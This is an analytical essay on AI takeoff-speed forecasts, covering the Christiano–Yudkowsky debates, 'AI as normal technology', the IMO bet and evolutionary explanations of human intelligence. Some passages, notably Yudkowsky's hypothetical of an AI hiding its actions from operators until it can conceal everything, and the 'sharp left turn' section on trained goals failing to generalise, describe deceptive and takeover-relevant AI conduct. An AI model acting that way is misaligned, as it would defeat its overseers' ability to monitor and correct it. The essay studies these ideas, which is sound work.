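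AI Impacts looked for cases in which world output had broken the same rule, doubling over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The exceptions it found, including a probable one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, are all from prehistoric or ancient times, for which estimates of output are very rough. This favours Christiano, but the world economy has sped up dramatically only a few times, so history provides few real tests of the rule.

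World output is also a poor measure of how powerful AI has become. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI makes ten times cheaper and half on things it cannot affect. The same purchases then cost 55% of what they did before. If AI makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, they cost just over 50%. An enormous difference in what AI can do barely changes the measure, because people still pay full price for everything else. World output could therefore grow modestly while AI transformed some parts of life.

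### Fast progress in AI, slow changes in society

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, creating the next large language model is invention, using it to power a better tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. They also separate early adoption, when people learn what a product is good for, from adaptation, when organisations and laws change to make full use of it. They restated their case, including its economic part, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*,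 published in September 2025.

1. AI benefits or harms people when they use it, not when a company develops it.
2. To use it well, people need products, skills, and new ways of organising work, all of which take time.
3. Better AI does not remove most of these delays.
4. The effects on society will therefore be gradual, even if AI itself improves rapidly.

These forecasters' main historical example is the electrification of factories, which Narayanan described in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power, but the results were disappointing. It took them about 40 years to learn to deliver power wherever they needed it and to rearrange the building around the assembly line. They also had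 to change how they hired and trained workers.

This argument comes entirely from the history of technology. A critic, Scott Alexander, brought biology into the debate. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that life on the African savanna did not select for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools, data and training and is not fixed by biology. Forecasters have indeed improved without evolving, but that does not show how close even well-equipped forecasters are to the limit.

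Some evidence suggests that capabilities and their social effects need separate forecasts. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, forecast what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he was wrong about the direction of AI's social effects, which he conceded in a discussion with one of them. This is only one case, but it suggests that even an unusually good forecaster of capabilities can misjudge their social effects.

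The argument does not depend on slow progress in AI, so news about AI's capabilities can hardly refute it. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, but in the 2025 guide Narayanan and Kapoor told these new sympathisers that they had misunderstood it. They added that a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either. Evidence for or against the argument has to come from how people use AI.

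In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan reported his team's measurements of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, released over about two years. Their accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy may always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely use it for those. Or it may fail unpredictably 30% of the time at everything, so somebody has to check all of its work. Unreliability is a plausible reason for slow adoption, but unlike the slow reform of an industry, it is a technical fault that developers may fix.

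He also estimated that writing and fixing code was only about a third of software engineers' work before AI. The rest includes finding out what customers want and taking responsibility for the finished product. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, a project would take two-thirds as long, so engineers would do 1.5 times as much work. That limit disappears if AI learns to do the other two-thirds, as the faster forecasts assume. He also points out that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI nearly matched them almost a decade ago. This is evidence against rapid replacement, but growing demand for translation may be hiding how much of the work AI now does.

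*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that they move too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI is like earlier technologies. The effects may be gradual only at first. The replicator example supports this objection, since the better technique spread almost unnoticed before it took over the industry. Slow adoption so far could be followed by decades more of slow adoption or by a surge in the near future.

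By 2026 Narayanan was stating a clearer exception to his position. In the guide, he and Kapoor had argued that self-improving AI would not become superintelligent, because many of the obstacles lie outside it. In Seoul he said that their framework holds unless a discontinuity, such as one from self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from past ones. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, citing clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years however quickly AI designs the drug. In the abstract of his May 2026 seminar for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), he takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate most mental work, but still expects its effects to unfold over decades.

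Christiano expects weaker AI systems to transform the economy before much stronger ones arrive, which requires businesses to adopt the weaker ones within a few years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, but AI keeps improving fast, very capable systems could arrive in a world that earlier systems had barely changed. Forecasters who expect a sudden jump predict something similar.

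### Whether the dispute is really about AI

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes are mostly about how technology changes in general. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think human-level AI is coming and will remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. In their view, the two camps disagree on three questions that technical knowledge of AI can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stall.

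Fisher and Severini explain the last question by comparing how fast innovations and bottlenecks, the problems that hold up further progress, multiply. If bottlenecks multiply faster, technology stagnates. If both multiply at the same rate, progress is steady. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and growth explodes. They cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years. This is evidence of growing bottlenecks, but it does not show what would happen if AI greatly increased the supply of researchers.

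The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree about whether technological growth as a whole will level off. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but he thinks each new technology builds on the last, so the whole series grows exponentially. He extends this pattern back through the evolution of life to the Big Bang. Modis thinks the whole series is itself the middle of a larger S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so it is hard to tell from past data who is right. Modis ran into this difficulty himself in 2005, when he fitted a curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. It has since reached about 92%.

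Fisher and Severini's account fits much of the gradualists' side. Hanson and Christiano disagree about what minds are like but reach similar conclusions because both expect AI to resemble earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their dispute with *AI 2027* as a clash of worldviews, in which each side reads the same evidence differently. The account's division into two camps fits less well, because Christiano expects an enormous transformation but thinks it will build up through weaker systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor insist that they are not sceptics.

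Fisher and Severini go too far, however, in suggesting that these questions are beyond scientific proof. Several of them depend partly on technical facts about AI, such as how much a single change to a learning algorithm can improve performance and whether agents become reliable. Christiano's prediction about output will eventually prove right or wrong. Hanson told AI Impacts that he might change his mind about intelligence if biologists found important design differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

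## AI forecasters who expect small improvements to produce a sudden jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, accepts that every powerful AI will have slightly weaker predecessors but denies that they must matter much. In his view, AI could improve in small steps, and its progress might even look smooth on a graph drawn afterwards, while the world changed all at once. Yudkowsky defended this view against Hanson in 2008 and against Christiano in 2021, relying heavily on human evolution both times.

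### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

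The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built computer tools partly to build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones.

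Yudkowsky answered that human brains did take over the world, and that Engelbart's tools lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. A mouse may help a programmer write a better program, but it does not give the programmer a better brain. By contrast, an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the designer.

In 2013 Yudkowsky set out the argument at length in a technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He wanted to replace loose analogies with estimates of how much extra intelligence a given effort produces, and to use history and evolution to constrain those estimates. Kurzweil had expected computer chips to keep doubling in density every year and a half even after AI surpassed people. Yudkowsky replied that this pace depends on how fast human engineers think, so it would not hold for engineers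 who thought a million times faster.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander objects that someone who wants to get away from analogies should stop bringing up chimpanzees. This is a little unfair, because a single case can show that something is possible without being a model for other cases. But Yudkowsky often uses the human case to argue that something is likely, and that requires more than one example.

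### From technology to cognition to impact

In September 2021 Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" and then debated it with him online. In their record of the exchange, Yudkowsky mainly objects to the premise that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect. He thought this premise rested on the false intuition that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have at least 10% of the impact.

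He described a chain from technology (the ideas and parts that go into an AI) to cognition (how well the AI thinks) to impact (what the AI changes in the world). Smooth progress in one need not produce smooth progress in the next.

An AI built with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may be much less than 95% as intelligent, because the 19 may be of little use without the missing one. Similarly, an aircraft whose wings can lift only 95% of its weight stays on the ground.

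An AI's cognition can also improve smoothly while its effects change suddenly. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants to act against its operators and can hide 95% of what it does. It does nothing suspicious, because the other 5% would give it away. An AI that can hide everything has no such reason to wait, so a small gain in ability changes its behaviour completely.

Other gains have almost no effect. Yudkowsky believed that people could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save only 23 hours, while trials and approvals take months or years. He considered a car that handles 99% of road situations nearly useless on ordinary roads, though it might do well in a city built for it. He therefore expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effect on world output small until an AI was powerful enough to ignore both, and in his main scenario the economy grows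 at its usual rate until an AI kills everyone.

Up to that point, Yudkowsky's forecast resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's. But they think the obstacles will restrain very capable systems too, whereas he thinks such a system would not need customers or permission. The history of slow adoption cannot settle this disagreement, because every earlier technology needed people to adopt it.

### The Flyer, the pile and Bitcoin

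Yudkowsky challenged Christiano's supporters to find the precursors that Christiano's premise implies. Nobody had flown a slower version of the Wright Flyer before it, and a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of the same ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions. Yudkowsky also could not name a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

His cases are of several kinds, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

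| Case | What came before | What the case shows | Wider effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | Gliders, engines, wind-tunnel tests | A jump in performance | Small until others had built much better aircraft |
| First nuclear pile, 1942 | The same pile an hour earlier, not quite able to sustain a reaction | A jump in performance | Small from the pile itself; the bomb followed within three years |
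| AlphaFold 2, 2020, which predicts the shapes of proteins | AlphaFold, which was less accurate | A jump in performance | Small by 2021, in Yudkowsky's own view |
| Bitcoin, 2009 | Earlier designs for digital money | Market success | Grew over several years |
| Amazon | Other online shops | Market success | Grew over many years |
| Human beings | Earlier apes and hominins | New abilities and, eventually, enormous impact | Modest for most of our species' history |

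The Wright Flyer is good evidence that incremental work on parts can produce an ability that no earlier machine had, but it gives little support for expecting a sudden impact. Its longest flight on the first day lasted 59 seconds, and nobody depended on it for transport or defence. Similarly, Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, produced about half a watt when it first ran.

Bitcoin and Amazon are much weaker evidence about technology. People prefer a currency that others accept, and a shop with many customers can offer more goods at lower prices. A rival with 95% of the ideas may therefore get almost no business even if its product works nearly as well. These cases show that rewards can be very unequal, but not that a small technical improvement greatly improved performance. Bitcoin also took time to catch on, and the first well-known purchase with it, of two pizzas, came more than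 a year after its launch.

Yudkowsky's narrower claim still holds after this sorting. A precursor can contain nearly all the technology and still have little effect, because a break at one link of the chain is enough. But he also forecasts that an AI will go from little effect to overwhelming effect within a very short time. That requires the first working version to be powerful already, or to become powerful before anyone else catches up. The Wright Flyer met neither condition. The atomic bomb comes closer, as do human beings on an evolutionary timescale.

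### The inference from human evolution

For Yudkowsky, human beings show what kinds of mind are possible. His reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection changes a species by adding genes, and not too many of them.
2. Humans can master a vast number of fields that chimpanzees cannot, including metallurgy and nuclear physics.
3. Our ancestors did none of these things, so selection cannot have prepared us for each one separately.
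4. A fairly small change to an ape's brain must therefore have made it able to learn all of them.
5. Since such changes exist, AI developers may come across one too.

Natural selection favoured brains that could chip flint handaxes, make water pouches and outwit other people. The same brains later built nuclear power plants, with the help of ideas that spread far faster than genes. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a design can add a lot of general ability.

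The fourth step is the contested one, because researchers who credit human success to culture or larger brains would explain the breadth of our abilities differently. Even if the step is right, "small" means small relative to a chimpanzee. The last mutation that gave Lenski's digital organisms their hardest operation was also small, but nearly everything the operation relied on was already in place. Yudkowsky accepts something similar about brains. In a second conversation a few days later, he and Christiano discussed why dinosaurs never became intelligent, and he said that about 95% of what made the difference was probably already present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

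Yudkowsky acknowledged that the fifth step establishes only a possibility. Modern AI learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to its parameters, and he pointed out that this method can learn patterns much faster than evolution accumulates genes. He thought it had given GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a "weirdly shallow" kind of generality, wider than a chimpanzee's in some respects but less deep. AI might therefore earn a lot of money before anyone found the deeper kind, though he objected to treating that as the default.

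Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for technology, so a simple and very useful change could have taken a long time to appear. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to open a sales department, and whose sales jump when it opens one. AI companies are unlikely to leave such an obvious improvement untried. Yudkowsky agreed that aiming for generality should alter the curve, but denied that this was a reason to expect a smooth one.

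Alexander also tries to turn the human jump into a forecast. The seven million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees are 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common, and 1.4% of the history of AI research is about a year. That would leave too little time for a four-year doubling of the economy. He calls the comparison very forced, and its result depends heavily on the starting point. The same calculation gives about seven weeks if it starts from the first life and about eight years if it starts from the first primates.

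### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, named a related idea the "sharp left turn" in a July 2022 post, "A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn". He predicted that at some point an AI's abilities would generalise far beyond the tasks it was trained on. It might then master physics, bioengineering and psychology without separate training in each. He expected the good behaviour its developers had trained into it to generalise less well, so an AI that had seemed safe would become dangerous at about the time it became powerful.

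Soares's main analogy is again human evolution. Selection favoured individuals who left many descendants, and this produced hunger and sexual desire. When people became able to reason about almost anything, they did not adopt the spread of their genes as a goal, and they invented contraception.

The post thus claims both that abilities can generalise suddenly and that goals will not keep up. Contraception is relevant to the second claim but provides little evidence for the first. The first contraceptive pill came tens of thousands of years after the first people who could have understood the theory of evolution, so the example shows that a species' goals can diverge from what selection favours, but not that they do so abruptly. It would apply equally well to an AI whose abilities broadened over a decade, although its developers would then have more chances to notice the problem.

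In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution mainly to argue about goals. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people now sweeten their drinks with sucralose, which supplies almost none. They infer that training an AI to produce a result does not make that result its goal. The book also contrasts our general intelligence with the narrower skills of other animals, but the sweetener argument does not depend on a sudden jump in capabilities.

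### Innovation and industry

Christiano thought most of Yudkowsky's technological cases had the same explanation. A new invention is usually crude and not yet worth much, so few people work on it, and large jumps are common. When it becomes valuable, it attracts money and engineers, somebody tries each obvious improvement early, and progress becomes steadier. The Wright Flyer, for example, had to get much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry.

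He conceded that the atomic bomb was closer to Yudkowsky's end of the spectrum than almost anything else. But it took years and, in his estimate, tens of billions of dollars, and the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He thought that a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have made nuclear weapons a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, though not an absurdly large one.

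Yudkowsky's best answer concerned where to draw the boundary of an industry. In 1903 the world was spending heavily on ways to travel, but very little of that money went to aeroplanes. Companies could likewise spend a trillion dollars on AI while the decisive prototype came from a line of work that received little of it. Christiano's rule is that jumps are rare in crowded fields, but applying it requires knowing in advance which field the important invention will belong to. Christiano replied that AI research is nearly all "the same stuff", so a technique for general problem-solving would also improve the things companies already sell. That was a reasonable assumption in 2021, but it concerned techniques that had not yet been discovered.

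Rob Bensinger expressed the difficulty differently in a later published conversation with Yudkowsky and Christiano. Whether some undiscovered algorithm could run on modest computers and do science as well as people is a fact about the physical world, so he asked why the low impact of past innovations should bear on it. Someone who agrees with Christiano could answer that economics affects how crude the algorithm's first version will be and how many people will be looking for it, even if we can't use economics to determine whether the algorithm exists.

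Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at Open Philanthropy, suspected that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the technology than it seemed. Both agreed that an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence in two years would come before one that needed only two hours, but they disagreed about how long before. If the slower AI arrives five years earlier, it has time to finish, and the world changes over two years. If it arrives one year earlier, the faster AI overtakes it halfway through. Christiano expected a gap of years because he thought the time required would fall by about half each year. Yudkowsky saw no reason to assume such a steady decline.

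### The search for a bet

Christiano was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept saying reality surprised people like Christiano but didn't predict the surprises himself. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including test scores, wages, the size of industries and the revenue of particular products. Yudkowsky said he knew little about the period before the end and would normally extrapolate trends, just as Christiano would. He expected some trends to break upwards but could not say which. In 2015, for example, he could not have named Go. Christiano proposed counting how many trends broke, but they never agreed on a list.

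Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI looked very capable but added little economic value, if the AI industry grew slowly, or if performance departed sharply from its usual relation to model size. Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on a single project to build general AI would look a little like Christiano's world, and spending $10 trillion would look a great deal like it. The industry has grown very rapidly since then, but this is only modest evidence for Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky had not ruled it out.

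They also disagreed about language models. Both expected the confusion that GPT-3 often showed to disappear, but Yudkowsky thought this would take a large change in architecture, while Christiano thought bigger models and perhaps a different training objective would be enough. Later models are far less confused, and most of those with published designs still use GPT-3's transformer architecture. This favours Christiano, but it is not a clean test, because developers have also changed the training a great deal.

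New AI results did not settle much either. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of frontier AI. But neither man had forecast it, so Yudkowsky was scoring Christiano's view retrospectively, a practice Christiano had complained about.

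Christiano and Yudkowsky made only one firm bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post from early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would earn a gold medal at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. A gold medal would double the odds that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster. No gold medal would raise Christiano's odds by only about a tenth, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it at most 84%.

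Christiano warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people work, because few people had worked on automated proofs, the proofs had little commercial value, and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. Still, he said a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would be evidence that engineering effort mattered more than the steady growth of models.

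Yudkowsky won after OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level scores at the 2025 contest, and a commenter on the post reports that Christiano confirmed the outcome. The result came sooner than Christiano thought likely, but Google's systems had already reached the silver standard a year earlier, one point short of gold.

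## What explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Christiano both treat human evolution as serious evidence about sudden jumps, and they hardly disagree about the facts. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago. Where the two genomes line up, a little over 1% of their letters differ, though each has stretches that the other lacks. A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres and roughly 86 billion neurons, while a chimpanzee's has a volume of about 400 cubic centimetres and roughly 28 billion neurons. At most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees live in the wild. Humans number more than eight billion, farm much of the planet's land and have flown to the Moon.

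The timing also needs explaining. Human brains had reached about their present size by 300,000 years ago, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and industrializing about 250 years ago. Yudkowsky attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to a change in the brain's general abilities, Christiano to a change in what natural selection favoured, and many anthropologists to the way knowledge builds up over generations. These accounts are compatible but have different implications for AI.

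### A brain that is better at thinking in general

Yudkowsky's account has some support from psychology. Derek Penn and his colleagues argued in 2008 that only people reason about relations between relations. Many animals can learn to pick out two objects that match, but few can see that a pair of matching stones is like a pair of matching cups. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie attributed much of this ability to language, and chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" do better at such tasks. If Gentner and Christie are right, some of the ability that seems to come from a better brain is learned from other people.

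Small genetic changes can have a large effect on a brain. The human gene *ARHGAP11B* began as a partial copy of another gene about five million years ago, and a later change to a single DNA letter enabled it to increase the number of cells that produce neurons. When researchers put it into marmoset fetuses in 2020, the outer layer of the monkeys' brains grew larger and began to fold. Nobody knows whether the marmosets would have been more intelligent, because the researchers ended the experiment before birth.

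Fossils, however, show no single decisive change. In 2024, Thomas Püschel and colleagues found that over seven million years, brain size in our lineage grew gradually within each species rather than in jumps from one species to the next. The brain's organisation changed on a different timetable. Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues found that members of our own genus had ape-like frontal lobes until 1.7 to 1.5 million years ago. Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that the brain reached its rounded modern shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, when it was already as large as it is now.

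Yudkowsky's argument does not require a sudden change in the brain, because gradual growth could have taken our ancestors past a threshold in general ability. The delay before farming and industry is also short by evolutionary standards. But the delay matters for forecasting AI. People with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before they did any metallurgy, let alone nuclear physics, so something besides the brain had to change first.

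### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano argues, in reply to Yudkowsky, that evolution was not selecting for technology. This is based on the view that evolution makes continuous progress only on what it optimises, reproductive success. He thinks that once selection began to favour building on others' knowledge, that ability improved quickly but continuously. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so he does not expect a similar delay followed by a jump.

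Christiano thinks that people are clearly better than chimpanzees, but not nearly so far ahead, at the tasks selection did shape chimpanzees for. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who defends the argument, illustrates it with someone who studies physics for years and then takes up abstract algebra. The physicist learns algebra unusually fast because he already knows a lot of mathematics. Someone who measured only his algebra would see a jump, even though his physics had improved steadily throughout.

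Culture eventually helped humans reproduce far more successfully, so one could also say that evolution was selecting for it all along, but badly. Christiano accepts this description and gives two reasons why evolution did badly. Selection does not favor skills that will be useful only to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little by sharing knowledge that benefits the whole group.

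In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's argument into two questions. He asked whether there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether developers will continually pursue all the simple changes that would make their AIs much more powerful. The argument holds only if both answers are yes. Ngo put the probability of a yes at 50% for the first question and 30% for the second, which gives 15% for both if the answers are independent.

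Shah thought the answer to the first question was obviously yes, since humans did evolve from apes. Ngo then made the question more precise by defining a simple change as one that perhaps 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture could produce. He also imagined a breeder who keeps selecting the monkeys that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. On Christiano's view, the monkeys should improve much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump.

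Ngo's doubts came from the different possible reasons why chimpanzees lack culture like ours. He gave a 45% probability that culture would have helped them but was hard to select for, partly because speaking is useless without a listener and listeners can be deceived. This possibility fits Christiano's argument best, but chimpanzees help one another in other ways, so selection can overcome problems of this kind. Ngo gave a 40% probability that culture is of little use until a species has other skills, and 15% that cultural skills are too complex to evolve easily. Either of these would make a jump more likely even if someone had been selecting for culture all along.

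On the second question, Ngo pointed out that AI researchers have overlooked important ideas too. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Developers may also be unable to specify the ability they want, so they train their systems on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow. Shah replied that this still differs from the case of the apes, where nobody was selecting for intelligence at all. His reply seems right for abilities that customers already pay for. It is less reassuring about an ability whose value nobody has recognised, and Ngo doubted that an observer of chimpanzees would have predicted the value of culture.

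Nobody can run the breeding experiment, so Ngo's percentages are guesses. A commenter calculated from them that Ngo should be 85% confident that Christiano's argument fails. Ngo replied that he had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because after several layers of argument he was no longer sure he was considering the right question.

### Knowledge that outlives its discoverers

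The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that people owe most of their success to what they learn from others. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, he describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 beside Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate a Yandruwandha food made from a fern called nardoo, but they probably left out steps that remove a substance which destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha but lacked a recipe that earlier generations had worked out. Such recipes do not require anyone to understand why they work, and neither did improving the wheel in the Lille experiment.

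In 1993, Michael Tomasello and colleagues called the process behind such recipes the ratchet effect. Sahin explains that this process faithfully preserves existing knowledge while people add to it. Without faithful copying, each generation would have to rediscover what the last one knew.

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues tested whether people are born with better general intelligence or are mainly better at learning from others. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks concerned space, quantities and causes, while the social tasks involved copying a solution, following a gaze or understanding a gesture. On the physical tasks the children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks the children succeeded 74% of the time and the apes about half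 as often.

This fits Henrich's account well, but the comparison was not quite fair. Human experimenters tested everyone, so the apes had to learn from another species, and the children had a parent in the room. In later tests by some of the same researchers, children were also ahead on physical tasks by age four. They may have learned more from other people by then, or their brains may have matured.

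Henrich explains the growth of the brain with a feedback loop. The more useful knowledge a group has, the more its members gain from being good learners. Selection then favours larger brains and better social learning, which allow the group to accumulate more knowledge. The loop is hard to start because a large brain is a net disadvantage unless there is already a lot to learn, which requires earlier generations to have been good learners.

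Henrich suggests that life on the ground helped our ancestors past this obstacle. It freed their hands, made it easier to find tools that others had left behind, and exposed them to predators, which encouraged them to live in larger groups. Parents then began to form lasting pairs, which gave the young more relatives to learn from and more help while their brains grew slowly. He calls this part of his account speculative.

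### How a gradual change in the brain can cross a threshold

Suppose an ape invents a way to crack nuts, and each ape that knows the method passes it on to an average of R others over its lifetime. On average, the inventor passes it to R apes, they pass it to R² more, and so on. If R is less than 1, the average number of apes that ever know the method is 1 ÷ (1 − R).

| R | Average number that ever know the method |
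|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| Above 1 | No fixed limit |

A small improvement in copying makes little difference at the top of the table but an enormous one at the bottom. Above 1, the method can survive as long as the species does, and others can add to it. The apes' brains could improve by the same tiny amount each generation while their culture went from repeatedly disappearing to accumulating.

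A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out a weakness in this kind of argument. Some skills are much easier to copy than others, so they cross the threshold at different times. A species might learn to pass on fishing long before house-building, so its total stock of skills could grow smoothly. Ngo agreed the point was good, but thought that accurate copying matters more when some skills depend on others, since losing one then means losing everything built on it.

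Henrich published a model in 2004 that adds the size of the population. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the next model to copy. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β measures how much copies vary, and N is the number of people learning from one another. In a larger population, somebody is more likely to surpass the original. Skill therefore increases only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

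| α ÷ β | Smallest population in which skill increases |
|---|---|
| 7 | about 620 |
| 8 | about 1,670 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |
| 10 | about 12,400 |

If 5,000 people very slowly became better at copying, so that α ÷ β fell from 10 to 8 over many thousands of years, a difficult skill would keep deteriorating until the ratio reached about 9.1, then start improving. If the improved skill fed more people, the population N would grow and the skill would improve faster. This increase in speed would be gradual because the formula uses the logarithm of N.

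### The Tasmanian case

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. They had about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate a lot of fish, but stopped doing both between about 3,800 and 3,500 years ago. Henrich argues that there were too few islanders to maintain their most difficult skills once they lost contact with the mainland.

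Critics doubt that the Tasmanians lost skills they needed. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the environment than on population size, and that simple tools were adequate in Tasmania. The climate had also warmed since the ice age, so people had less need for bone points to make fitted clothing. Krist Vaesen and colleagues added in 2016 that hunter-gatherers often learn from their parents, whereas the model assumes they learn from the most skilled person in the whole population.

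Comparisons across societies give mixed evidence on whether larger populations have more kinds of tools. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing equipment in ten societies in Oceania. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, Tonga had 55 with 17,500 people, and Hawaii had 71 with 275,000. The Trobriand Islands, however, had only 19 with about 8,000 people. Studies of hunter-gatherers by Mark Collard and colleagues found that the environment explained differences in tools better than population did. Population size and contact with other groups probably affect how much knowledge a society can retain, but Tasmania is a poor test because too much else changed there.

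Stone tools give a longer record. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault reported in 2024 that making a tool took two to four kinds of step until 1.8 million years ago, four to seven until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. Chimpanzees and untrained people can make tools with up to six, so the later increase suggests that knowledge had begun to accumulate. The acceleration came while brains were growing gradually, as we would expect if culture had crossed a threshold. But steady improvement in the brain could also have caused it, and accumulation might have started earlier in wooden tools, which rarely survive.

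### What corresponds to evolution in AI

If culture explains much of the gap, the speed of human progress is not straightforward evidence that a slightly better AI would be vastly more capable. *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* (Berglund, 2020) attributes human progress to a switch from biological to cultural evolution. The comparison would hold only if AI made a similar switch in how it improves, which could involve an AI rewriting its own code or AIs coordinating with one another very quickly. Forecasters would then have to argue for such a switch directly, and the human case would add little to that argument.

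Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objects to a different part of the comparison. Many writers on AI safety compare evolution to the training algorithm and the human brain to the trained model. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can learn to do most kinds of mental work), he prefers to compare evolution to the engineers, the genome to the program they write, and a person's learning during life to training.

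Byrnes argues that automated search is good at designing programs that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms tend to be simple but take a lot of compute to run, so people design them. He adds that culture was hard to start because nobody gained from sharing ideas without listeners, or from listening when nobody shared any, and that developers do not face this problem. This makes a long delay followed by a jump less likely, but a human designer can still suddenly discover a much better learning algorithm.

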